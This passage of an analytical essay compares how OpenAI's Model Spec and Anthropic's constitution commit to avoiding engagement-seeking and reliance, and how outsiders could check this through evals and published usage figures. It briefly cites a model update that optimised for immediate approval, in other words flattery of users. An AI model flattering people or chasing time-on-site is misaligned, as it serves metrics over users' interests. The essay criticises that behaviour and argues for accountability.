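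### What the labs promise and what outsiders can check

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, forbids the assistant to pursue revenue or sell upgrades for OpenAI's sake. It also asks the assistant to avoid trivial clarifying questions, and lists generating text among possible side effects because it can use up the user's time and money. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe another section added that month, which discourages language that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant.

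In March 2026 OpenAI described its commitment more broadly in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, saying that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" rightly allows for the Spanish lesson, but it also leaves OpenAI to decide which minutes were beneficial, which the metrics have trouble measuring.

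OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version, which is organised around five values, on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage criticising a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which fairly describes the April 2025 update. The model should consider how users might respond after more thought, but should not treat its guess as their decision. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI moved the section on side effects to a lower level, where users can override it. This seems reasonable for time, since a user with time to spare should be able to ask for a longer answer.

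Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. This defines time well spent better than any row in the table, but it is also the hardest to measure.

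Outsiders can test part of this. With its March post, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Independent researchers can also run their own tests for hooks and flattery. Such tests examine replies to prepared messages, so they can detect a teaser but can't show whether real users finish sooner or come back with the same problem.

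They also don't cover how a company chooses between two versions of a model. OpenAI says that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it uses live tests to track votes, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", but it doesn't define the last of these. If a usage pattern means more messages per day, a company could train every model to follow the Spec and still choose whichever version people used longest. The usage data that Rijo reports show what people ask about, which doesn't settle the question either.

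The results of those live tests are missing. For each new version, a company could publish the change in minutes, messages and return visits, along with the share of users who said they had got what they came for. Meta published something like this for its character chatbots, but it was trying to raise engagement, so the figures were evidence of its success. A company that says it isn't trying to raise engagement would have to publish the same figures to show that minutes had fallen, or had risen for a good reason.
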